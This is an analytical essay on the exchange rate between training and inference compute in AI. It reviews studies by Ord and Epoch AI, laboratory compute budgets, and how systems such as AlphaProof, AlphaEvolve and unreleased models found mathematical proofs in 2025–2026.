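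The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that using ten times as much inference compute often improves performance as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pretraining compute. But these rates apply to modest changes. Villalobos and Atkinson found that each technique worked efficiently only over a limited range, beyond which more of one kind of compute could barely make up for less of the other.

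ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported that OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles with six samples each and 87.5% with 1,024 samples each, using about 172 times as much computation. The higher setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle, according to the forum post *Scaling inference*.

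Both results came from the same trained model, so the 12-point difference was due entirely to inference. At the Hex rate, 172 times the inference would have the same effect as about 80 times the training. But nobody trained a second o3 with 80 times the computation, so the test measured only the gain from more inference.

The most recent comparison across models is *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), which examines whether a developer could evade a legal limit on training compute by running a smaller model for longer. Ruiloba Portilla collected scores on four tests, grouped the models by estimated training compute, and plotted the average of the best ten at each level of token use. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations reached 70% with 111,300 tokens for the whole test,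 while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million.

That is about 14 times as many tokens, close to the rate in Hex. (Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, which does not match his token counts.) The agreement is probably partly luck. A smaller model uses fewer operations per token, so if the models with a tenth of the training compute were also smaller by a factor of √10, 14 times the tokens would take only about 4.5 times the operations. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their training compute, so many of his figures are estimates. Models in different groups may also have used different algorithms.

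He also found that scores levelled off at high token counts in every period he examined, although this happened at higher counts for newer models. Each curve combines different models, so it does not show how a single model's score would change as it used more tokens. The curves also do not cover repeated sampling with a verifier, which did so well on problems with reliable tests.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, released on the same day in 2025, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger model had about nine times the training compute of the smaller one. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the same proportional increase in tokens raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more from additional tokens. In general, the larger model benefited more from additional tokens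 on harder tests, but these estimates are rough because each model was tested at only a few settings.

An exchange rate between training and inference treats them as substitutes. The SciCode result suggests that on hard problems they can also be complements, because more training makes each additional unit of inference more useful. A developer who spends less on training and puts the savings into inference may therefore gain less from that inference than the average rate suggests.

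Charts of these results can also mislead because they usually put computation on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying the computation by the same factor. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord pointed out that brute-force sampling produces a similar shape, so o1's published chart could not show how much better its reasoning was than brute force. He guessed that it was better, but OpenAI's published numbers provided little evidence either way.

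### What the exchange costs

The choice between more training and more inference depends heavily on how many questions a model will answer. Suppose a developer has used 10²⁶ operations to train a model that uses 10¹⁴ on each query, enough for about 500 tokens from a model with 100 billion parameters. The developer wants the improvement that ten times as much training would bring. If the Hex rate applies, which is assumed here for illustration, 15 times as much inference would bring the same improvement.

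The additional training takes 9 × 10²⁶ operations however many people use the model, while the additional inference takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per query.

| Queries over the model's lifetime | Extra cost of ten times the training | Extra cost of 15 times the inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| 640 billion | 9 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 trillion | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |

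For a million queries, extra training takes more than 600,000 times as much compute as extra inference. Training takes less compute only after about 6.4 × 10¹¹ queries. A service that answered a billion queries a day would need about 21 months to reach that number, and developers often replace a model sooner.

Increasing both training and inference can take less compute than increasing either alone. With a trillion queries, the developer could increase training by a factor of about 3.7 and inference by a factor of about 3.2. At the Hex rate, this brings the same improvement with an extra 4.9 × 10²⁶ operations, little more than half as many as training alone would need.

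The same rate implies that performance stays constant as long as *T*^1.18 × *I* does, where *T* is the total training compute and *I* is the total inference compute. The sum *T* + *I* is then smallest when *T* is 1.18 times *I*, or about 54% training and 46% inference. Under the 2023 rule of thumb, the best share for training would be between half and two-thirds. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* drew on that rule to argue that laboratories should devote similar amounts of compute to each.

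The example leaves out several things that could change the decision, including model size. Ten times the training usually produces a larger model, which uses more operations per token. If the model grows by a factor of √10 and writes answers of the same length, the break-even point rises from 6.4 × 10¹¹ queries to about 7.6 × 10¹¹. If the developer uses the entire increase in training compute to enlarge the model, the break-even point rises to 1.8 × 10¹².

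A developer can avoid this extra running cost by training a small model on more text. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) explains that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, far more than is optimal under the Chinchilla scaling law, and that the extra training lowers the total cost once a model handles enough requests. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the optimal size under that law for their training compute. Developers evidently expect heavy use and are willing to spend more on training to reduce the cost of each answer.

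The example also gives every query the same amount of extra inference, but most queries, such as a request for a dinner recipe, don't need 15 times as much computation. If only one query in 100 gets the extra computation, the break-even point rises 100-fold, to about 6.4 × 10¹³ queries. A developer can't limit extra training to the hard queries in the same way, because every query runs on the same parameters.

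Operation counts also omit the time a chip spends reading the model's parameters from memory to generate each token, which is often longer than the time it spends on arithmetic. An operation during inference can therefore take more chip time than one during training. Training and inference compute can also be traded for each other only within limits. In a worked example about running many copies of a model, Epoch AI put the usable range at "often a few orders of magnitude", beyond which returns diminish in both directions.

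### Where the gains since 2024 came from

Developers of reasoning models increased both training and inference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had more reinforcement learning than Claude 3.6 and could also think for much longer. Ord tried to separate the two effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025).

He plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, drew a trend line, and measured how far the older model fell below that line. This gap is the improvement from training at the same answer length. He attributed the rest of the improvement to longer answers, which were up to 30 times as long as the older model's.

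| Test | Points gained at the same length | Points gained from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| A mock version of the AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had credited training and longer answers with about half the improvement each. They estimated the effect of training by switching off Claude 3.7's extended thinking. Ord pointed out that even then the model wrote about twice as much as Claude 3.6, so their figure for training included some benefit from longer answers. He had to assume that Claude 3.7 started from Claude 3.6, which Anthropic has not confirmed. If it started from a better model, training on reasoning contributed even less at a fixed length than his table suggests.

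Ord's percentages depend on the order in which he added training and inference. He first gave the model its new training and then let it produce longer answers. He could instead have started by giving an older model more inference. GPT-4o gained only about four points on the 2024 AIME from voting over 64 answers, while o1 scored about 65 points above GPT-4o with a single attempt. In that order, training accounts for nearly all of the gain.

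Voting is a poor substitute for a long chain of thought, so the two calculations are not exactly symmetrical. But they suggest that most of the gain came from combining reinforcement learning with longer answers. Longer answers were of little use until the training taught models how to use them, and most of the training's benefit came through that extra length. Ord's figures are more useful for understanding cost, because they show how much of the improvement a customer has to pay for again with every question.

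Later that month Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, directly compared the returns from reinforcement learning and inference. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's AIME scores, one against training compute and one against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord worked out that each covered a factor of about 100. Over that range, inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. He concluded that a developer would need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.

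By this rule, ten times as much reinforcement learning replaces only about three times as much inference, whereas in Hex ten times as much training replaces 15 times as much. Ord thought this was because a model learns so little from each attempt. He estimated that reinforcement learning supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

Increasing reinforcement learning was inexpensive at first because developers had used so little of it. If o1's reinforcement learning added 1% to the cost of its pretraining, ten times as much would add only 10%, and the developer would avoid tripling the cost of every answer. This advantage ends when reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for Grok 4 in July 2025. After that, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5.

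Ord also estimated that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times more pretraining, would require a million times more reinforcement learning. He assumed, citing Jones among others, that 100 times the pretraining was worth about 1,000 times the inference. The rate Jones reported gives 225 times the inference, which lowers Ord's estimate to about 50,000 times more reinforcement learning. That would still be far too expensive for a company that already spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining.

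In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepted that reinforcement learning improves performance largely through longer outputs, but thought Ord's evidence for the factor of 10,000 was weak because he had estimated slopes from a few points on charts without numbers. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In a study at much smaller scale, one training method improved more than twice as steeply as the type of algorithm DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero.

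The reply also showed that newer models can do as well with shorter answers. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Better training had replaced nearly nine-tenths of the tokens, though the cost fell only by a factor of about three because each token was more expensive. Overall, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year.

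An inference bill can also be high because the task is larger, not because the model thinks more about the same task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge. If one model costs $10 to run on a task a person would do for $1,000, and a newer model costs $100 on a $10,000 task, both cost 1% as much as the person. By this measure, the newer model is more capable but doesn't rely more on inference. Someone who looked only at the number of tokens would see a tenfold increase and might wrongly attribute the improvement to inference scaling.

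Ord concluded in 2025 that inference was the only kind of scaling left, because pretraining had stalled and reinforcement learning was becoming too expensive. The sharp fall in pretraining loss during 2026 made that conclusion out of date. His analysis of the first reasoning models still explains well where their users' costs came from, but it cannot be extended to later models, which combined better pretraining, more reinforcement learning and longer runs.

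### How laboratories divide their compute

Outsiders who can't separate the effects of training and inference might still compare what laboratories spend on each. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development, which includes training, and about half for inference for its products. In 2024, research and development had received the larger share. Epoch AI has also collected spending figures for three other companies.

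| Company and period | Research and development compute | Inference compute | Research and development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published their figures when they went public. The Anthropic figures come from press reports, and Epoch AI estimated the inference cost from the company's reported revenue and profit margin. More recent numbers come from Anthropic's filing for a share sale. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and that less than a third of this is estimated to have gone to serving customers.

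The accounting categories in these figures do not correspond to search and learning, which limits the support they give to the case for learning. The laboratories spent at least half of their compute on making models, and OpenAI's even division is close to the split that the Hex rate recommends. But Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments instead of the final training runs. Many of those experiments will have helped to improve later models, or shown researchers what not to try.

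Research budgets also pay for a great deal of search, because reinforcement learning generates candidates during training, as AlphaZero's self-play did. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference that improves answers for customers from inference used in training, and argues that the policy consequences depend on which one grows. Companies put the two in different categories in their accounts. Serving customers also includes millions of short replies that involve no search.

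Even the total for inference is uncertain. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that it is debatable whether to count the computation used to run these models as the laboratory's, since the laboratory receives only part of the revenue and may not be able to move the chips to research.

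Chips are increasingly suited to long runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. The two figures differ because the agent measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This growth makes long chains of thought and agent runs cheaper to provide, but the figures don't measure how much of the new capacity people use for them or how much better the answers become.

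Laboratories could settle much of this with data they already have or could easily collect. Outsiders would need to know how much computation a reasoning model's reinforcement learning used, which pretrained model it started from, and how many tokens it generated for each published score. Leading laboratories usually keep at least one of these confidential. The most informative experiment would be to train copies of one pretrained model with different amounts of reinforcement learning, then test each copy at several inference budgets. Jones did the equivalent for Hex with about 600 hours of graphics-card time, but only the companies that own the strongest language models can do it for those models.

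## Search and learning in the systems that solved hard mathematics

The problems that the strongest language models have solved offer some evidence about what training and search each contribute, though outsiders can't rerun those models with less of either. Mathematics provides the best evidence because a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A system can try a million proofs and the checker will reject every wrong one, so verifier errors don't limit search as they do in other fields.

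### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof comes closest to treating mathematics like Go. Thomas Hubert, Rishi Mehta, Laurent Sartran and colleagues described it in a 2025 *Nature* paper, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

AlphaProof searches over Lean states and tactics the way a board-game program searches over positions and moves. A Lean state lists the known facts and the goals still to prove, and a tactic is a line of code that carries out one step of reasoning. If the goal is to show that *n*(*n* + 1) is even for every whole number *n*, one tactic splits it into two goals, one for even *n* and one for odd *n*, and further tactics prove each of them. Lean computes exactly what remains to be proved after every tactic and rejects any that don't apply, which gives AlphaProof an exact simulator that a search over ordinary text lacks.

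A network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need, much as AlphaZero's network proposed moves and estimated the result. The tree search needed one change to handle tactics that split a goal into cases. The proof has to cover every case, so the search judges the split by its hardest one. In the example, a quick proof for even *n* doesn't help much if the system can't prove the odd case.

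AlphaProof's network learned first from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 proof steps that people had written in Lean. To give it practice problems, a language model translated roughly a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. Some translations were wrong, but the system could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. AlphaProof then learned from the proofs that its own searches found, following AlphaZero's loop, which DeepSeek had failed to make work in ordinary text.

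For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again after it receives the question. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof trains on them until it can solve the original. This training changes the network's parameters, as learning does, but uses the computation on a single problem, as search does.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. It spent two to three days on each, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand. DeepMind's separate geometry program solved a fourth problem, and together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

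The *Nature* paper also measured how much extra computation helped on a set of past olympiad problems. With two minutes of search on one of Google's AI chips, AlphaProof solved about 33%. With 12 hours, or 360 times as much, it solved about 44%. Training on variants, with a thousand times as much computation again, raised this to about 58%. Search alone was still helping at 12 hours, but each tenfold increase in search had added only about four percentage points, and each tenfold increase with variants added about five.

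### Gold medals without Lean

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and DeepMind each solved the first five problems but not the sixth, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest time. The olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

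Better learning had made the Lean tree search unnecessary for this contest, but probably not search in general. DeepMind said its model explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them before answering. It had also trained the model by reinforcement learning on theorem-proving problems and given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning and more inference compute. Neither company disclosed how many attempts its system made, how the system chose among them, or how much computation it used.

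Yichen Huang and Lin Yang showed that month how much difference search could make without further training. They had publicly available models write a proof, look for errors in it and correct them, over and over. Their software accepted a proof only after it had passed the model's own check several times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five of the 2025 problems this way. The same model had earned less than a third of the points when other researchers picked the best of 32 answers. The comparison is not exactly fair, because the cycle could use more computation on a problem than 32 short attempts.

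Tree search was also still in use. Harmonic's system Aristotle also solved five of the 2025 problems in Lean, using a version of Monte Carlo tree search. It combined that search with a language model that first sketched a proof in ordinary language and suggested intermediate results to prove. Two quite different mixtures of search and learning had therefore reached the same score.

### AlphaEvolve

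Some mathematical questions ask for an object instead of a proof, and a short program can measure how good the object is. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at DeepMind presented in a 2025 paper of the same name, searches for such objects by improving programs. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it. Then the system repeats four steps:

1. It picks some of the best programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
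2. A Gemini model proposes changes.
3. The system runs the changed program and scores the result.
4. It stores the program if the result is worth keeping, while preserving some variety.

AlphaEvolve found a way to arrange 593 spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size. The previous best known arrangement had 592. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. On more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known result about three-quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time.

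The model's parameters never change during a run, so any progress between the first program and the last comes from search. But the search needs good proposals from the model. Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time on two problems, and the results got worse both when the system stopped building on earlier programs and when it used only a smaller language model.

AlphaEvolve searches by running and scoring programs, so it can show that something is possible by finding an example, but it can't prove that nothing better exists. For example, the number of steps needed to multiply large *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as *n* to some power, and AlphaEvolve's method gives a power of about 2.79 when applied repeatedly. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI lowered the power to 2.25, and the following month it proved that no method can do better. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson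 (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more shocked by the second result, because he had not expected proving any such limit to be much easier than settling P versus NP.

### Training during the search

AlphaEvolve's model keeps the same parameters however many thousands of proposals it makes. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), Mert Yuksekgonul, Daniel Koceja and colleagues also search for programs or objects with a high score, but they train the model on its own attempts during the search.

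Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, which is the wrong aim for a discovery. Suppose one approach always scores 0.5, while another scores 0.3 nine times out of ten and 1.0 the tenth time. The first has the better average, 0.5 against 0.37. But someone who needs a single excellent answer should prefer the second. The researchers therefore trained the model to increase a quantity of the form

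(1/*β*) log E[exp(*β* × score)],

where E means the average over attempts. A larger *β* gives more weight to the best scores. With *β* = 10, the first approach is still worth 0.5, but the second is worth 0.77.

The system chooses which earlier solution to build on using a version of AlphaZero's selection rule. This version uses the best result each starting point has produced instead of the average.

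The researchers used the open model gpt-oss-120b and a few hundred dollars of computation per problem to beat AlphaEvolve's record on a problem posed by Paul Erdős. It involves splitting a list of whole numbers into two equal halves so that no single difference between the halves occurs too often. People had reached a figure of 0.380927, where lower is better, and AlphaEvolve had reached 0.380924. Training during the search reached 0.380876, an improvement about 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

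The best evidence that learning helped is that the same model did worse when given the same number of attempts, about 25,600, but no training. This comparison covers only problems with a numerical score. In the full system, as in AlphaZero's training, each attempt served as both search and learning.

### How AI found the proofs of 2026

The most famous results of 2026 came from general-purpose models that their developers have not released. In May, for example, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or tailored it to search through proof strategies.

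| Result | Model | Agents | Time | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bound on the Riemann zeta function, August | Unreleased research version of Claude | About 60 in the successful session | A day and a half for that session | 31 million, including a failed session |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Internal OpenAI model, stronger than GPT-6 Astra | About 10,000 | 88 hours | About 130 billion |
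| Exponential Time Hypothesis, October (Anthropic's refutation) | Internal research version of Claude | Not reported | Not reported | 14 million |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, November | Unnamed, non-public Anthropic model | Not reported | Third day of the run | Not reported |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Claude, version not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The August result has the most detailed history. According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and this time Claude coordinated a team of subagents, copies of the model working on parts of the problem. They ran thousands of numerical checks and wrote hundreds of short programs. They found a new lower bound related to the hypothesis, but not a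 proof of it.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, was far larger. The proof shows that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI launched the effort on September 1 after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. In the passage Willison quotes, it also mentioned "the step change in performance of our internal model". OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company used Codex, its programming tool, to pool the insights of groups of agents. OpenAI mathematicians directed the work, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

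Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) put the cost of the solution in the millions of dollars. The controversy was about unpublished research by outside mathematicians, so it is hard to say exactly how much humans contributed.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2^*n* steps. The hypothesis held that the exponent must grow in proportion to *n* for any algorithm. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. Claude found its core on October 16 without human input, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The paper's statement about its origins does not mention a scaffold or a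 number of agents.

OpenAI refuted the hypothesis independently, also with an internal model. Both companies had their results checked in Lean, but a Lean check doesn't show whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. AI models made that comparison for Anthropic's proof, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider found that OpenAI's Lean statement covers a weaker bound than its paper does, but that the weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis.

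Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any input that fits in a computer, it would do no better than trying every combination. Its advantage can be shown only by proof, so a system like AlphaEvolve, which judges programs by running them, would have had no basis for keeping it.

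The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture came from quantum computing but is about polynomials. It states that if a polynomial of degree *d* takes yes-or-no inputs, always gives a value between 0 and 1, and varies a reasonable amount, then at least one input has a noticeable influence on it. This implies that an ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential input until the rest hardly matter, and so predict a quantum computer's answer on most random inputs without reading exponentially more of the data.

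A start-up called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof with a research system it built to run copies of Anthropic's model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the system later improved the result twice and Lean accepted the final version. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, citing PSI's project notes, reported that AI wrote the mathematical statements, the draft paper and the Lean proof. David Turturean, who developed the system, reviewed the paper.

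In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had been surprised not to see his conjecture among the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, because he assumed OpenAI had tried to prove it. PSI's success might therefore be evidence that its scaffold helped, or Anthropic's model might just have been better at this problem. Aaronson says he does not know what the scaffold contributed.

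A mathematician played a larger part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced the proof on November 20. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started the search in an easier setting, then steered it towards one where he thought he could combine two ideas. He said a late suggestion from Claude was crucial. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

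### Dividing the credit

These cases provide plenty of evidence for learning. General-purpose models made the discoveries, and OpenAI's large Navier–Stokes run followed an improvement in the model. Anthropic's model refuted the 27-year-old Exponential Time Hypothesis using only 14 million tokens. At an assumed $30 per million tokens, that would cost $420, against about $3.9 million for the Navier–Stokes run. If 10,000 agents shared that run equally, each wrote about 13 million tokens, nearly as many as the entire refutation took.

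A low-cost solution can still involve a lot of search, though. Fourteen million tokens would fill more than a hundred long books, and the model probably examined and dropped many ideas. Companies also tend to publish the attempts that worked. In summer 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, and put the cost of the tokens at roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read this as the cost per problem and pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

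For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI disclosed some of the failures. Its agents sent 4.9 million messages across all the problems it tried, 2.7 million of them on Navier–Stokes, so about 45% went to other problems. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to only one of the Millennium Prize problems it had attempted.

The zeta result is the best support for Noam Brown's case for search. The same version of Claude failed when it tried ideas one after another and succeeded when it organised a larger search, with no training in between. That is only one comparison, and the second session may have benefited from luck or from knowing what had failed. The use of 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes is weaker evidence, because nobody has reported what 100 agents would have done.

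The successful session also fits the view that reasoning models have learned to search. AlphaProof's designers wrote the rule that decides which branch to explore next, but in the zeta run, Claude decided how to divide the work and which ideas to pursue. People still had some influence through their prompts. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's prompt for another proof told the model to use as many as 64 agents in parallel. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thought most of the prompt was meant to make the model put in enough effort.

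The merged view therefore explains these results well, but the companies haven't published enough of the models' working to show how the models chose among ideas.

The results also partly support Sutton, because all of these systems evaluated their ideas and kept the ones that worked. AlphaProof and *Learning to Discover at Test Time* also kept learning while they worked, as he demands. The other systems are harder for him to explain, because they began with the human knowledge in their pretraining text, which he expects to hold a system back in the long run. According to PSI, its proof builds on ideas from several earlier mathematicians. These models evidently went beyond the human work they started from, although a system that started without it might someday go further.

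### Work without a checker

AlphaProof used Lean at every step of its search, but in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, the agents spent 88 hours reaching a solution before the Lean work began. The ten results from the summer followed the same order. In both cases, the models had to judge for themselves whether an idea was promising for most of the search, as they would in a subject with no proof checker.

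That is encouraging for other kinds of research, but mathematics still benefits from having a checker. OpenAI could let thousands of agents pursue ideas that might be wrong because Lean could check the final proof. Developers can also use proof checkers to reward correct reasoning in training, and a model trained this way may judge an unfinished proof much better than an unfinished business plan. None of the companies has disclosed how much of this training these models received.

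The models did much less well at explaining proofs to people, a task that no checker can score. The 372 results that OpenAI released in October included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for much of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her as saying that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and the claims she needed were scattered across the text. When Alpöge tried to produce a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

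The same models therefore did far better, on the same theorems, at the part that a program could check. Lean doesn't check whether a proof is clear, so a search that stops once Lean accepts the proof does not reward a better explanation. Lack of effort may also account for some of the problems with the explanations. When Moshkovitz asked Astra for the claims she was missing, it assembled them from different parts of the paper.

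People have since explained some of the proofs. Four researchers wrote an exposition of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof that Aaronson called beautiful. Human experts also worked through an October proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

Outside mathematics, these methods should work best on problems with a quick test that wrong answers rarely pass. AlphaEvolve has already improved how Google schedules work in its data centres, because a simulator could score each proposal. A chemist can test a proposed catalyst, but each experiment may take days, so a search with 25,600 attempts is impractical. For a legal argument or a history of a war, a longer search would help only as far as a person or another model could judge the drafts.
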